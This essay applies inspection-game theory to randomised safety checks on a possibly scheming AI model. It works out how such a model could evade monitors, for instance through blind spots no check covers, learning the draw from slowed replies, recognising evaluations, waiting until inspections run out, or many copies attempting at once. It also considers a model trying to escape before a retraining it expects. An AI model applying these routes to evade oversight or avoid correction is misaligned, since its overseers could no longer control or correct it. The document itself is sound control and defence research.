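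Many AI safeguards have no formal rule that an engineer could prove they follow. To prove that a monitor catches every harmful change to a program, the engineer would first need a formal definition of "harmful". A narrower property, such as "never deletes the logs", is easier to define and prove, but catching every other kind of harm still depends on the monitor's judgement.

A proof can also contain mistakes. Fitzi and colleagues acknowledge that some protocols in one of their earlier papers were not secure in all the cases they had claimed, as another cryptographer had pointed out. Having a computer check each step guards against such errors, but it doesn't show that the premises are true. Their later proofs assume, among other things, that the participants have secure channels between them and that the adversary corrupts only one of the listed sets.

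## Random and undisclosed checks

A developer who chooses safeguards at random can create independence that an adversary can't undo. Even if the model knows every safeguard and how the developer chooses among them, it may not know which one it will face. Most of the theory comes from arms control, and most of the field evidence from police patrols and ticket inspections.

### Three checks and one draw

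Suppose a developer has three checks but can run only one on each act. Check A fails in situations of type 1, B in type 2 and C in type 3, and each works in all other situations. The model has this information and can wait for any of the three types.

If the developer always runs A, the model acts in a type 1 situation and gets through with certainty. A fixed rotation is no better once the model has worked it out. If the developer instead picks one of the three checks uniformly at random, the results are:

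| | A runs | B runs | C runs | Chance of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Evades | Caught | Caught | 1/3 |
| Type 2 | Caught | Evades | Caught | 1/3 |
| Type 3 | Caught | Caught | Evades | 1/3 |

The model gets through one time in three, whichever type it chooses. Knowing the odds doesn't help it.

No other odds give the developer a better guarantee. If the three probabilities are unequal, one check runs more than a third of the time, and the model can choose the type of action that check misses. By picking its type of action at random, the model can also guarantee itself a one-in-three chance of evading any given check. The two guarantees are equal, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they always are when two sides with directly opposed interests each choose from a finite list of options and may randomise. This is called the minimax theorem because the developer minimises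 the model's maximum chance of success.

Randomising is useful here only when the developer can't afford two checks. Any two would together catch all three types, so there would be no need to choose at random.

Equal odds are best only if the types are equally harmful. Suppose an undetected act does 1 unit of damage in types 1 and 2 but 4 units in type 3. Under a uniform draw, the model would choose type 3, for an expected damage of 4/3. The developer does better by running A and B four times in nine each and C one time in nine, which makes the expected damage 4/9 for every type. This evens out the damage across types, much as Golany and colleagues advised spreading a budget across sites.

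### Four steps and a fourth type

Now suppose that serious harm takes four separate steps, and that the developer checks each one before the next can begin, with a fresh uniform draw every time. The chance that the model evades all four checks is at most:

(1/3)⁴ = 1/81, or about 1.2%

This is the product rule again, and it is valid against an adversary. Even if the model can choose any type at each step and learn which check ran last time, its chance at the next step is at most one in three. The independence comes from the developer's random draws, not from any assumption about where the checks are weak. A developer who drew once and ran the same check at all four steps would lose this protection, because the model could act in type 1 each time and succeed at all four steps whenever the draw was A, which happens one time in three.

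The bound fails if there is a type 4 that none of A, B and C can detect. The model then acts in type 4 at every step and evades every check with certainty. The draws are still independent, but hiding which check will run doesn't help when every check misses type 4.

Fixing this requires a check that catches type 4, and even one that catches nothing else helps. If the developer adds such a check, D, the best strategy is to use D 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. The model then gets through 60% of the time whichever type it chooses, and its chance of getting through four steps is about 13%. That is much worse than 1.2% but much better than certain failure. However, the developer has to know about type 4 before building D.

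### Inspection games

Game theorists call situations like this inspection games. An inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following the rules, and that person may gain by breaking them. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field grew out of studies of arms control in the 1960s and has spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

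Ticket checks are a simple case. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) works out how often a transport company should check passengers who care only about money. Such a passenger is indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With a hypothetical €3 fare and €60 fine, that is one trip in 20. Fines should then just cover the cost of the inspectors.

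In Munich they covered only about half of it, although the fares, fines and frequency of checks roughly fitted the formula. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because the checks weren't purely random in practice, since regular dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them. A model that is good at recognising evaluations could undermine a developer's random tests in the same way.

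Whether a check deters a model depends on the odds of getting caught, as it did for a model that recognises blind spots imperfectly. With one check drawn from A, B and C, the model is caught two times in three, so the draw deters it only if a success is worth less than twice what it would lose by getting caught. With four steps, its chance of success is 1 in 81, so the draws deter it only if a success is worth less than 80 times that loss.

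Whether the other side can see a check happen also matters. Avenhaus considers a nuclear or chemical facility that faces one inspection during the year and a thorough one at the end. The operator gains more from a violation the longer it goes undetected. If the operator sees the first inspection, it can start cheating as soon as the inspectors leave. Assuming inspections never make mistakes, Avenhaus's formulas imply that the penalty must then be at least half the gain from a full year of cheating to keep the operator honest. If the operator can't tell when the first inspection takes place, a penalty of about 37% of that gain is enough.

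*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes harm that builds up over many acts, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material that adds up to a bomb. Suppose the inspector has three inspections to spread over ten periods, the thief needs four successful thefts, and a theft during an inspection ends the game without further penalty. The inspector should make every set of three periods equally likely, which gives the thief a one in six chance (about 17%) of completing the bomb. Inspecting each period independently with a 30% chance would give the thief 0.7⁴, or 24%. The fixed total does better because each period without an inspection makes inspections more likely in the periods that remain.

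The inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded. This is useful because an inspector normally doesn't know that number, and neither does a developer whose safeguards have all missed something.

But a thief can exploit a fixed total if the inspector commits publicly to the schedule, for instance by spinning a roulette wheel that others can verify. Von Stengel shows that the thief then behaves legally while any inspections remain and steals in every period after the last one. The chance that the last four periods are free of inspections is again one in six, so the thief does just as well as before and never risks getting caught. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the frequency of inspections instead of the number. A developer whose auditors have a visible monthly quota should probably do the same, even if it means accepting the extra seven percentage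 points.

### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport can't watch every road and terminal at once. They used to run one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order, so anyone who kept notes could predict the next one. In August 2007 they began using a program called ARMOR to choose the checkpoints, and that November they extended it to patrols with dogs. As Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008) explain in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, the program is designed to counter attackers who study the patrols, learn the odds and then choose the best target for themselves. It randomises the checkpoints and patrols, making protection more likely for the targets that matter most.

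In the program's own model, three dog teams following its schedule did better than six teams that patrolled terminals uniformly at random. On one Friday the police's expected score was 1.37 with the three teams and −1.47 with the six. This suggests that weighting the odds helps, but the scores depend on payoffs that the police's experts estimated and on attackers behaving as the model assumes.

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports a test that relaxes the second assumption. Volunteers played a pirate-and-treasure game for money against different defence schedules. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform random ones in every condition, whether the players could observe the defence perfectly or not at all. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that they tested volunteers rather than terrorists.

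Evidence from the airport itself is weaker. Seven stops at the checkpoints in January 2009 turned up firearms, but nobody knows how many weapons got past. The police reported more arrests after the program began, according to *Security Applications* (Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, 2009). But a larger budget had also let them run several checkpoints a day instead of one, which could explain the increase. Pita, Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the arrests are not a controlled experiment.

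The best field comparison comes from the Los Angeles trains, where Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Security Games in the Field*, gave a team of two officers one of two kinds of schedule for catching fare dodgers over 21 weekdays. The team averaged 15.52 captures per 30 minutes with game-theoretic schedules and 9.55 with uniform random schedules, which the officers could adjust. The difference was statistically significant, so weighted random checks seem to find more offenders than uniform random checks, even when officers can improvise. The result doesn't show that fewer people dodged fares, and a fare dodger is a much less careful opponent than a scheming model that waits for a blind spot.

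None of these studies measures the attacks that the patrols deterred. Taylor and colleagues consider this generally impossible because it would mean counting attacks that never happened.

### What to hide and what to publish

The draw has to stay secret until the model can no longer change its plan. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of learning the draw at each step, perhaps because one of the checks slows down its replies. Its chance of evading the check at any one step rises from 33% to 40%, and its chance of evading the checks at all four steps roughly doubles, from 1.2% to 2.6%. People are also bad at producing random sequences, so a machine should make the draw, and the model must have no access to that machine.

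The odds can be public, because the guarantee of one in three already assumes that the model knows them. Taylor and colleagues likewise argue that knowing about ARMOR, which appeared on local television and in *Newsweek*, doesn't make it less effective. Publicity may even help, since a check can only deter those who have heard of it.

Whether to publish what each check can and can't see is a harder decision. Take the three checks again, with a type 4 that all of them miss, and suppose the developer doesn't know about it. If the model doesn't know either and picks one of the four types at random, it gets through half the time:

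1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2

If the developer publishes the details, outside critics may find type 4, and a repair would bring the model's chance back down to one in three. If the critics miss it, the model might find it and would then succeed every time. Assuming the model always finds what the critics miss, publishing is the better choice only if the critics have more than a 75% chance of finding the gap in time for a repair. Secret details can also leak, and if there is a 20% chance that the model learns about type 4 that way, the threshold falls to 60%.

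These numbers are invented to illustrate what the decision depends on. Secrecy is worth more when the model would otherwise learn a lot and the critics are few or slow, and less when the details are likely to end up in training data anyway. A developer can also show the details to outside reviewers in confidence, which gets some of the criticism without informing the model. But this works only if the reviewers' notes stay private, and a handful of reviewers will find fewer problems than the whole field would.

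Successful deterrence also hides the schemer from the developer. In von Stengel's game with a public commitment, the inspector never catches anyone. A developer in that position would see no violations and might conclude that the checks were unnecessary. Brown and Cox's best-informed attacker, who sometimes didn't attack at all, poses the same problem.

### When deterrence fails

Deterrence works only on an adversary with something to lose. Pita, Jain and colleagues note that even a terrorist who is caught may gain from the publicity. If an attacker loses nothing by being caught, any chance of evasion makes an attempt worthwhile. Taylor and colleagues mention attackers who are determined to attack whatever the consequences, and suggest modelling them by treating not attacking as a large loss.

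A scheming model could be in that position without being reckless. Suppose it expects the developer to retrain it next month, which would remove its hidden aim. If getting caught would lead to the same retraining, it loses nothing by trying, and even a 1 in 81 chance is better than none. To deter such a model, the developer would have to make honest behaviour lead to a better outcome for it than getting caught.

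Deterrence can also fail when a single success is enough. If success is worth a thousand times what the model would lose by being caught, odds of 80 to 1 against success won't deter it. The checks can still stop the attempt if they run before the harm rather than in a later audit, but the number of attempts then matters a great deal. If 81 copies of the model each try once at the same time, with separate draws, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. If they try one after another and the developer shuts down every copy at the first catch, the chance stays at 1 in 81.
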